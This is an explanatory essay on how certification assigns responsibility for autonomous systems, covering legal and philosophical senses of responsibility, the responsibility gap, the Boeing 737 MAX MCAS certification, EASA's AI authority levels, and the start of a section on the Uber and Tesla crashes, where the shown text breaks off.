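# Who decides and who answers: assigning responsibility when autonomous systems are certified

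## What certification does, and what it means to be responsible for an automated decision

Certification is a formal finding, by a public authority or a body it recognises, that a system, an organisation or a person meets stated requirements. Aircraft designs, cars, medical devices, ships' officers and pilots all need some form of it before they may enter service, though it may be called approval, authorisation or licensing. For most of its history, certification concerned machines that people operated, and after an accident the law could first consider the responsibility of the person at the controls. An autonomous system makes some of that person's decisions itself. Whoever approves it therefore has to settle who decides, who can step in and who answers for harm, which used to be clear without the approver having to settle it.

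### Forms of certification

Under type approval, an authority examines a product design before sale, and its approval covers every unit built to that design. The European Union admits cars to its market this way. The United States relies on self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the federal vehicle standards, approves no vehicles or equipment, but periodically tests some that makers have certified. NHTSA once told a business asking about aftermarket seat covers that it had nothing to certify, since no federal standard covered them. The law still counted the seat covers as vehicle equipment, which makers must keep free of safety defects. The same reasoning applies to any new technology that the standards do not yet mention. In its *Recommended Best Practices for Importers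 of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment*, the agency defends self-certification as cheaper and quicker than testing before sale, and points out that the law requires a maker to use "reasonable care" when it certifies.

A third party, independent of both maker and buyer, can also do the assessment. *Certification*, a glossary entry from the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X, reproduces a narrow definition from the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, under which only a third party's finding counts as certification and a maker's own statement is a "declaration". Everyday usage and most legislation are looser.

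Licensing attaches to a person or a company instead of a product. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, give the example of a driving test, which establishes that a learner is competent enough to bear responsibility at the wheel. Until then, anyone who lets the learner drive unsupervised is negligent. They also distinguish licences for types, such as a drug or a car model, from licences for single works, such as a bridge. The difference affects what counts as evidence. If one patient hallucinates after taking the malaria drug mefloquine, an authority learns almost nothing about whether the drug performs as approved. It needs to know the rate of hallucinations among everyone who takes the drug. A fleet of identical robots poses the same difficulty, because one collision seldom shows whether the approved design was good enough.

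### What a certificate settles in law

A certificate does not guarantee that a system is free of risk. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018) describe certification as a legal rather than scientific judgement that a system is "safe enough", with the authority accepting the remaining risk. According to ISO/IEC 17000, as quoted in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a statement of conformity also does not by itself "provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

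*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) explains that, under English law at that date, a regulator's approval of a product does not stop an injured person from suing in tort, the branch of law that compensates people for civil wrongs. Approval does help the maker's defence, since compliance with minimum standards is generally evidence of reasonable care and makes it hard to sustain a claim that the product was defective. Conversely, *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) observes that developers who ignore industry standards risk sanction even where no law requires those standards. A certificate thus grants permission to sell or operate a product and provides evidence for a later trial, but the court still decides who bears the loss.

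### Automatic, adaptive and autonomous machines

Fisher and colleagues classify machines by what determines their actions. An automatic system, such as a washing machine, runs through a fixed cycle with preset options. An adaptive system adjusts itself to feedback. Engineers apply the term even to simple feedback control, but the important adaptive systems for certification are those whose behaviour changes after approval, through learning in use or through retraining and updates. A home thermostat that learns when the household gets up is a simple example. An autonomous system makes its own decisions and acts on them without direct human intervention. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, picks its route and stops to recharge.

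A system can have one of these properties without the other. A driverless car with frozen software is autonomous but not adaptive, while the thermostat adapts but decides very little. Either system's certificate can become outdated. Current certification, as Fisher and colleagues describe it, often assumes that engineers can identify a finite set of hazards beforehand and that these hazards stay the same for the life of the system. But the streets a car drives on change even if its software doesn't. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of an American workshop series, therefore concluded that assurance holds only for its intended context and is never permanent.

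### Three kinds of control

People can control a machine directly or indirectly. A driver who steers and brakes controls the car moment by moment. A remote supervisor may only be able to stop or override the machine. A designer, or whoever sends out a software update, influences everything the machine does without directing any single action.

The power to override is the hardest of these to judge from paperwork. On PACT, a scale of autonomy that aerospace engineers use, a machine at level 4a acts only if a human approves, while at level 4b it acts unless a human objects. Burton and colleagues discuss AI Clinician, a system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. A doctor gains little from the recommendation if she works out her own answer first, but if she accepts it unexamined, she does not exercise the control that the design gives her.

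Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of a supervisor as someone who plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors, intervenes, and learns from the result. People lose attention when they monitor for long periods, and constant intervention defeats the purpose of automating. The authors therefore argue that as automation grows, effective control shifts to the work done before the machine acts and the review afterwards, with intervention reserved for conditions specified in advance. If they are right, a scheme that considers only the person who can stop the machine will overlook the people with the most influence.

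### Four senses of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart opened his best-known discussion of responsibility with a story about a drunken sea captain, recounted in *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job. He was also responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking helped to sink it, and a court could find him responsible in a third sense. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt Hart's scheme to automated systems in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. They take for granted Hart's category of mental capacity, which concerns whether a person is fit to answer for anything, and use four senses of responsibility.

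| Sense | Meaning | Test | Can a machine bear it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Having contributed to bringing an outcome about | The actor was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome | Yes |
| Role | Having the duties that come with a position | The duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties | Tasks only; no legal or moral duties |
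| Legal liability | Being legally bound to pay compensation or bear a penalty | In negligence: a duty of care, a breach, and harm that the breach caused and that lies within the scope of the duty | No |
| Moral | Having to justify an outcome, and deserving blame for it if one fell short | Causation, a real choice and reasonable foresight; for blame, also a failure of moral duty or care | No |

Some of these senses presuppose others. Causation is generally necessary for liability and moral responsibility, but it isn't sufficient for either. Ryan and colleagues note an exception: a person can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence. A legal duty must exist before anyone can be liable for breaching it, but identifying who held the duty doesn't establish that they failed in it. People often overlook these distinctions.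 Porter and colleagues cite NHS England, which advised investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether because readers take it to imply blame.

An invented accident shows how these senses of responsibility can diverge. A delivery robot on a pavement meets a man kneeling to tie his shoelace. It classifies him as a rubbish bag, squeezes past and breaks his wrist. Its maker trained the vision system on few images of people close to the ground. The grocery chain that runs the fleet employs one remote supervisor for every twelve robots. The supervisor on duty has a stop button, and an alert reaches her screen two seconds before the impact, while she is guiding another robot across a road. The city issued a permit after checking the robot's speed and brakes.

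The causes include the robot's manoeuvre, the thin training data, the staffing, the missed alert and even the spot where the man chose to kneel. These causes alone do not make anyone guilty. Looking at roles narrows down who might be responsible. The robot had a task but no duties. The maker had a duty to test its vision system on people in unusual postures, the chain had a duty to staff its control room adequately, and the supervisor had a duty to watch the robot and stop it when necessary. By the criteria of Porter and colleagues, however, the supervisor's duty was a bad one, because she could not reliably perform it in two seconds and it conflicted with her duty to the other robot.

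In a negligence claim, a court would ask whether the chain owed the man a duty of care, which it surely did, whether such thin staffing breached that duty, and whether the breach caused his injury. If the supervisor herself had been careless, the chain, as her employer, would normally pay for that too. The city's permit would help the chain's defence but would not decide the case. Moral blame would fall less on the supervisor, who had no practical chance to prevent the collision, than on any manager who had read complaints about the twelve-to-one ratio and chose to keep it.

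In practice, the supervisor may suffer most. Porter and colleagues call the nearest human operator a "liability sink" because that person is often the easiest to sue, and a "moral crumple zone" because that person is a target of blame. An approval scheme can put someone in this position just by assigning them, on paper, a duty that no one could carry out.

### The responsibility gap

Suppose now that the maker tested the robot thoroughly and the chain staffed its control room generously. The robot learned the manoeuvre by itself, over weeks on one street where low objects had always turned out to be rubbish. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that no one may be responsible for harms of this sort.

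1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if that person had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives.
2. A machine that learns in operation acts on rules that nobody wrote, and its maker and operator cannot, even in principle, fully predict what it will do.
3. Maker and operator therefore lack enough control over some of its actions.
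4. Society will keep using such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
5. There is therefore a growing class of harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

The argument also depends on the machine itself not being a candidate for responsibility. Porter and colleagues argue that it is not one because it cannot choose not to act as it does.

The second premise rests on an account of how responsibility used to change hands. The maker used the operating manual to tell the operator what the machine would do, and so transferred control, and responsibility with it, to the operator. If the machine departed from the manual, responsibility returned to the maker. This arrangement fails when the machine learns. Matthias imagines a lift that learns traffic patterns by trial and error and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a costly meeting.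 The maker can prove that average waiting times will fall but cannot predict this wait. The lift learns partly by making errors, so careful programming cannot remove them all.

Burton and colleagues place the responsibility gap between two others. The semantic gap is the difference between what designers intend and what they manage to specify. For example, a vision system rates an object 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame and, in an almost identical next frame, 26% likely to be a human and 67% likely to be a road sign. The designers did not intend this, but they cannot list every situation in which it must not happen. The liability gap concerns compensation. If a human courier had carelessly knocked the kneeling man down, the courier's employer would have been vicariously liable. A robot is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort, so there is no vicarious liability, and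 the victim has to prove that the chain or the maker was at fault or that the product was defective. The English statute on defective products, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, requires no proof of fault but gives the maker a defence if the defect arose after it supplied the product. Behaviour that a robot learns on the street fits this defence well, to the victim's disadvantage. Burton and colleagues trace all three gaps to unpredictable surroundings, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines.

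The main reply to Matthias is that responsibility does not require foreseeing the particular harm. Putting an unpredictable machine to work is itself a human decision, and people can attach duties to it beforehand. A paper on autonomous weapons from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) argues that authorities who knew, or should have known, that a weapon's effects were unpredictable are morally responsible for the bad outcomes of deploying it, and that designers, manufacturers and operators with the same knowledge share that responsibility. Matthias half concedes the point in a footnote, where he allows that a maker might be responsible for selling learning lifts without disclosing their dangers. He sets this aside as a different matter, but for certification it is nearly the whole issue.

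Simpson and Müller use the example of a bridge to show how such duties work. Public rules set a "tolerance level", meaning the conditions the bridge must withstand. The engineer has to build to that level, an official has to inspect the bridge, and road users have to respect the posted limit. If a 7-ton truck brings down a bridge marked for 5 tons, the driver is responsible. If the concrete contained too much sand, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector as well. If the rules were too lax, moral responsibility may rest with the public. But if a once-in-300-years flood sweeps the bridge away, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money needed to build for that flood was better spent elsewhere. Assigning duties therefore leaves fewer cases in which nobody is responsible, but does not eliminate them.

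Baum and colleagues go further, arguing that people who set an AI agent to work have a role-based duty to specify the conditions under which it acts, inspect what it did, and revise those conditions. When harm follows, they are judged on whether their precautions were adequate to the role, regardless of whether they foresaw the specific act. They must answer for the harm even without fault, because they had the opportunity to take precautions. If nobody can make a system overseeable, the duty is not to deploy it. This account closes the gap by separating answering from blame, though a critic may object that Matthias was asking about blame. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) still divides the field into "fatalists", who think the gap irresolvable, and "deflationists", who trust existing institutions to deal with it, with constructive proposals in between. *The Start Button Problem* (2025)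 finds no consensus on any proposed solution to the moral gap. An approval authority can act without that consensus. It needs somebody who is bound to prevent harm, explain it and pay for it, and who has the means to do so, whether or not anyone deserves blame afterwards.

### Writing the duties down

Regulators can write such duties in two styles. A prescriptive rule fixes a design feature, a number or a test that every system must meet, such as a top speed of 6 km/h for delivery robots. A goal-based rule states an outcome, such as not endangering people on the pavement, and leaves the applicant to show how to reach it. Applicants often do so with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Ryan and colleagues point out that a safety case can also set out who is responsible for which risk, so that a court can later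 use it to judge whether each party was diligent.

Under either style, a scheme that admits an autonomous system into use has to answer four questions.

1. Who or what makes each decision?
2. Who can stop the system or change it, and with how much time and information?
3. Who answers to the regulator, who to the court, and who to the victim?
4. Who answers for behaviour that changes after approval?

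## Airliners: the Boeing 737 MAX and Europe's scale of authority for aviation AI

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. The software did not learn and did what its designers had programmed it to do. But Boeing and the FAA had counted on pilots to correct a malfunction within a few seconds, without good evidence that airline crews could.

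### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation. Boeing's tests showed that the new engines and their housings tended to lift the nose when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle grows too large. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, found that without correction the aircraft risked failing the federal handling requirements. To correct the problem, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer that moved the horizontal stabiliser. Pilots adjust, or "trim", this tail surface to keep the nose at a steady pitch.

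*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the American accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the original version worked.

1. MCAS became active only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted.
2. If the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold, which varied with speed, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
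3. Once the measured angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the trim switches on their control wheels.
5. If they did so and the measured angle stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

A sensor stuck on a high reading could therefore set off one activation after another. Each MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. Bloomberg counted at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment or birds had damaged such sensors on American aircraft, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

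Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker. It took data from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, had limited power to lower the nose, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the stick. The version the FAA certified on the MAX had none of these safeguards.

### How its authority grew

Boeing first intended MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres that airliners rarely perform, and limited it to moving the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

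Boeing did not keep its safety documents up to date with the redesign. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the software requirements after revision C, which covered only high speed. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing saw no need to update the analysis because it considered high speed the critical case. Its engineers did not think of MCAS as new, partly because the tanker already had it. According to the NTSB, Boeing did have pilots reassess the hazards in a simulator after the redesign, and it kept the same severity rating. The reassessment used the same assumptions about how pilots would respond.

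The rules for modified designs narrowed the review further. The FAA treated the MAX as a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Under its Changed Product Rule, an applicant examines each change and the areas that the change affects. The angle-of-attack sensors had not changed and MCAS did not affect them, so the rule did not require Boeing to examine how they affected MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and recommended extending it to "areas affecting a change".

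### The four-second assumption

During certification, a manufacturer rates how severe each possible failure would be, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. "Major" ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and the rating did not require MCAS to use a second sensor.

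The rating depended on four assumptions about pilots, which Boeing told the NTSB it had based on FAA guidance and used for all its models. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could override it with the ordinary controls, and that doing so would take no exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any extra force on the control column and would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

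The timing came from FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees.

Boeing expected pilots to overcome a movement of that size easily. But at the same rate, MCAS would reach its full 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would face more than twice the movement Boeing had allowed for.

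The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies to support the one-second and three-second figures. The three-second figure goes back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews monitored their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which failure is coming and how to respond, while pilots on a scheduled flight expect nothing to go wrong. FAA studies of general aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines, found that some took many seconds and a few took minutes to recognise and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study found that airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event. Yet applicants had to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was less than one second. Boeing could comply by using the standard figures and had no regulatory reason to measure how long airline crews would take.

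Boeing also had its own contrary evidence. In November 2012 an engineer emailed colleagues about simulator tests of a runaway stabiliser during a tightening turn. One pilot had recovered in about four seconds, but another had taken more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the severity rating, since some pilots might not recognise the problem quickly enough. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but apparently never gave it to the FAA, which did not require Boeing to do so. The test involved an unusual manoeuvre and did not reproduce the later accidents, but it showed that even a test pilot could take more than twice the assumed time.

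Boeing's simulator tests also omitted the cause of the failure. To test an unintended activation, Boeing moved the simulated stabiliser at the speed and for the time that MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier controls and noticed the nose dropping. Boeing did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which would have set off several alarms at the same time. It also did not treat repeated activations as worse than a single one, because it assumed that the crew would fully restore the trim each time.

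For some less usual flight conditions, Boeing did rate the failure "hazardous", which set a probability target of one in 10 million. Boeing combined the chance of a system failure with a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000.

The system itself could therefore fail as often as once in 10,000 and still meet the target. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests and that manufacturers did not normally use it in this kind of calculation.

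### What the crews faced

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished left sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran throughout the flight, and the left and right instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised the problem and told the crew to use two cutout switches, which disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. They trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. The captain reported the warnings to maintenance staff but did not mention the switches.

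The next day another crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft, as Lion Air flight 610, and faced the same alarms. MCAS first pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which deactivated MCAS. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each movement until the last few, which they did not fully reverse. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

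On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. The agency told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 appears to have tried this on 10 March 2019. Shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, the captain's sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees more than the other sensor. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly corrected it. He fully countered a second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim when the crew moved the switches. The switches stopped MCAS but disabled the pilots' electric trim. The crew had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the aircraft level. They could still trim with a hand wheel, but the wheel becomes harder to turn as speed and mistrim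 increase. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce those forces.

About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had turned the power back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

The two accident crews and the crew that landed safely all responded differently. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, said that "the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed". Some commentators blamed the pilots' inexperience or the airlines' standards. Lion Air did have a poor record, and the European Union banned it from 2007 to 2016. But both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and the design needed to be safe for the pilots who would actually fly it.

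### Who decided, and who knew

Boeing decided how MCAS worked, but the engineer who approved it said he did not know its most dangerous features. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he was unaware that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a ten-second delay in the pilot's response could be catastrophic. No engineers reported directly to him. In December 2015 another Boeing engineer had asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim, engineers discussed both repeated activation and faulty sensors, and decided that neither required a redesign for safety.

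The engineer who asked about the single sensor also worked on the FAA's behalf. Under Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA allows a company's own employees to decide whether its designs comply with the rules. These employees are supposed to act for the regulator, without pressure from their employer. Most aviation authorities delegate some work this way because manufacturers have expertise that a regulator would struggle to match. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. That office was responsible for all of Boeing's airliner programmes.

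The FAA at first delegated to Boeing the acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, the documents that set out how Boeing would show compliance. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. It initially kept approval of the stabiliser safety analysis, then delegated it to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a version of the flight control computer safety analysis because of errors, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the aircraft two months later.

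The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not object to extensive delegation, provided the regulator understood and supervised the work. It found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. It also reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated staff, who had to try to resolve problems within the company before involving FAA experts. The reviewers believed closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

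In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system, because presenting it as new might mean "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed to the plan. The FAA and Boeing later produced 88 "issue papers" on certification questions about the MAX, but none dealt specifically with MCAS.

Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA that MCAS now worked at low speed, and that FAA staff had seen it operate during test flights. This may well be true. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but that the information had reached separate groups in fragments.

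This fragmentation affected the manuals. On the morning Boeing's leaders approved the more powerful MCAS, its chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked an FAA official for permission to remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual and training material. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Forkner knew about it. As a result, the FAA board that assessed pilots' training needs did not fully understand MCAS, and airlines could not train their crews to manage a function they did not know about. Airlines were still responsible for maintenance and for passing on defects between flights, and Lion Air's second crew lacked important information from the first.

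The pilots thus had a duty to correct MCAS without knowing that it existed. This was a poor assignment by the criteria of Porter and colleagues, who hold that the duties in a sound role should be clear and achievable. Yet the FAA's own review after the Lion Air crash found no "noncompliances", according to an unfinished draft that the committee's staff read. Boeing and the FAA could meet the formal requirements even though the safety assessment relied on actions that the crews could not take.

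### Reform, and delegation in 2026

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, and the manufacturers of all other American airliners to reassess theirs, taking account of every alarm that might accompany a failure. It asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem, develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations were to set standards for cockpit systems that help a crew decide which alarm to deal with first, and to require that these systems be installed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that applicants justify the response time they assume for each failure, and that the FAA examine how a change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew.

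In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under the act, if a system can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, the manufacturer must disclose to the FAA how it works and how it can fail. For critical design features, the FAA must itself validate the assumptions about human behaviour before it can delegate findings of compliance or the review of safety assessments. The FAA must also approve the individuals who act on its behalf inside a company. Manufacturers must have a safety management system, a set of audited procedures and named roles for keeping a product safe throughout its life.

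The aircraft also changed. In the summary of its review before the MAX returned to service, the FAA (2022) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its authority as separate safety issues. The revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors, activates only once for each high angle-of-attack event, and lets pilots counter it with the control column alone.

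Since the reforms, the FAA has continued to delegate certification work to Boeing's staff, but the law now bars it from delegating review of the kind of assumption that went unexamined in the case of MCAS. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. Boeing has regained only part of a separate power, to issue the airworthiness certificate that each new aircraft needs before delivery. The FAA had taken this power away for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with the company and the regulator alternating week by week.

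### Europe's levels of authority for AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has directly addressed how authority is divided between people and systems, though only for AI. EASA's concept paper on machine learning describes three levels of application, each split into two parts, based on what the system does and how much authority the person keeps. The examples in this table are illustrations.

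| Level | What the system does | Person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Full | A display outlines the runway in a camera image |
| 1B: cognitive assistance | Supports a decision | Full | Software suggests a radio frequency, and the pilot selects it |
| 2A: cooperation | Carries out tasks under the person's direction | Full | An assistant taxis the aircraft along a route the pilot has chosen |
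| 2B: collaboration | Decides and acts under supervision, and can share out tasks with the person as conditions change | Partial | A virtual co-pilot takes over navigation while the pilot deals with an engine fault |
| 3A: overridable automation | Decides and acts by itself, and alerts a person when needed | Limited | A cargo drone calls on a remote pilot if it meets a problem |
| 3B: non-overridable automation | Decides and acts with no human override | None | A cargo drone chooses a landing site and lands with no human able to intervene |

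An applicant's duties depend on the system's level. All applicants must describe the system's tasks and its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed and approved to operate. They must also assess its safety and security, control the quality of the training data, show that the trained model performs as intended, reduce the remaining risks, and give users explanations they can act on. At Level 2, they must also address how people and the system communicate, share tasks and recover from misunderstandings. In slides from November 2025, EASA marked objectives as "L1+" or "L2+" to show the lowest level at which each applies. It also moved overreliance, the danger that people trust a system too much, from the ethics requirements to those on human factors.

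The guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2, and it excludes learning in operation. Developers must freeze a trained model before approval, so it cannot keep learning in service. If they retrain it, the new version is a design change that also needs approval. EASA thus avoids, for now, the learning machines that Matthias had in mind when he described the responsibility gap. The applicant answers for a fixed version of the system, as it would for any other part of the aircraft.

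EASA has begun to turn this guidance into regulation. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025) and opened a three-month consultation. The proposal sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, it covers AI that assists people and AI that teams with them, which correspond to Levels 1 and 2.

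This first proposal is generic. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. EASA intends to amend the rules for aircrew, air traffic controllers' licences, air traffic management and aerodromes, among others. Until EASA adopts the specifications and completes this second step, the levels remain mainly a guide for applicants rather than a complete set of binding rules.

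Manufacturers will also need an agreed engineering method for meeting the requirements. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, have been developing one together, called ED-324/ARP6983. It sets out a process for developing and approving aviation products that contain machine learning, and its first edition concentrates on models that developers train before use. It was still a draft when EASA opened its consultation. The division of work resembles that in conventional aviation software, where the regulator states what an applicant must achieve and an industry standard describes an accepted way to do it.

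### Would the scale have exposed the MCAS assumption?

MCAS would have fallen outside EASA's scheme because it was conventional software with no machine learning. This exclusion is a weakness in the scheme, since a pilot struggling with an unwanted command has the same problem whether or not the software was trained on data. But suppose Boeing had been required to place MCAS on the scale.

Boeing could have argued for Level 2, since pilots could stop MCAS with the trim switches. A reviewer would have had reason to ask how pilots were supposed to supervise a function their manuals did not mention. Level 3A would have raised a similar question, because at that level the system alerts the person who has to intervene, and MCAS had no alert of its own. Level 3B would have contradicted Boeing's safety assessment, which depended on the pilots' ability to override. None of the levels suits a function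 that acts without the crew's knowledge and needs the crew to correct it. An honest classification would therefore probably have exposed the decision to leave MCAS out of the manuals.

The scale would have been less likely to expose the four-second assumption. A level records how much authority the design gives a person, and on paper the MAX's pilots had plenty. Only testing can show whether they could use that authority with the stick shaker running and their instruments disagreeing. An applicant who had copied the response time from old guidance could have claimed the same level as one who had measured it.

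EASA's human-factors duties might have prompted such a test, but the United States already had a similar rule. It requires manufacturers to show that trained crews can safely perform all the tasks associated with their equipment, whether it is used alone or together with other equipment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had neither identified MCAS as subject to this rule nor assessed it for compliance. Under EASA's scale, a company could similarly avoid close examination by presenting a new function as a small addition to an old one, unless the regulator checked the description itself.

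Boeing could have run a more direct test before certification by putting ordinary airline pilots in a simulator, making one angle-of-attack sensor fail without warning, letting every resulting alarm sound, and timing the pilots' response. The NTSB's recommendations point towards tests of this kind, which would work equally well for conventional software and for a trained model.

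## Human supervisors: the Tempe and Key Largo crashes

The pilots of the 737 MAX were flying the aircraft themselves when MCAS intervened. On the road, companies have instead asked people to sit behind the wheel while software drives and to take over if it makes a mistake. Two fatal crashes in the United States happened under this arrangement. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian after its operator had spent much of the trip looking down towards her phone. In Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed a young woman while its driver was reaching for his phone.

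### No federal approval of the division of control

Because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, no federal authority had approved how either car divided control between person and software. Uber's vehicle was a Volvo XC90, which met every federal standard when it left the factory. Uber then installed its own automated driving system, which performed the whole driving task while engaged. Uber also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. This broke no federal rule, since the standards required neither feature.

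According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), NHTSA had no standards for automated driving systems and no procedure for testing them. The agency invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but neither required nor evaluated them. By late 2019 it had received 16 assessments, although 62 developers held permits to test in California alone.

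NHTSA regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, but a test vehicle with a person supervising the software does not clearly fall under either. Arizona's 2015 executive order required only that someone, inside or outside the vehicle, direct its movement if necessary. A second order, issued less than three weeks before the Tempe crash, asked companies testing empty vehicles for a written statement. Uber always had an operator on board, so it submitted nothing. Arizona's ordinary traffic laws required drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians and forbade them to watch video at the wheel, but the specific duty to monitor the software came from Uber's procedures.

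Autopilot is a Level 2 driver-assistance system on the six-level scale published by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road at all times. But the scale only classifies systems, and no authority had established that Tesla's customers could or would supervise the car in this way.

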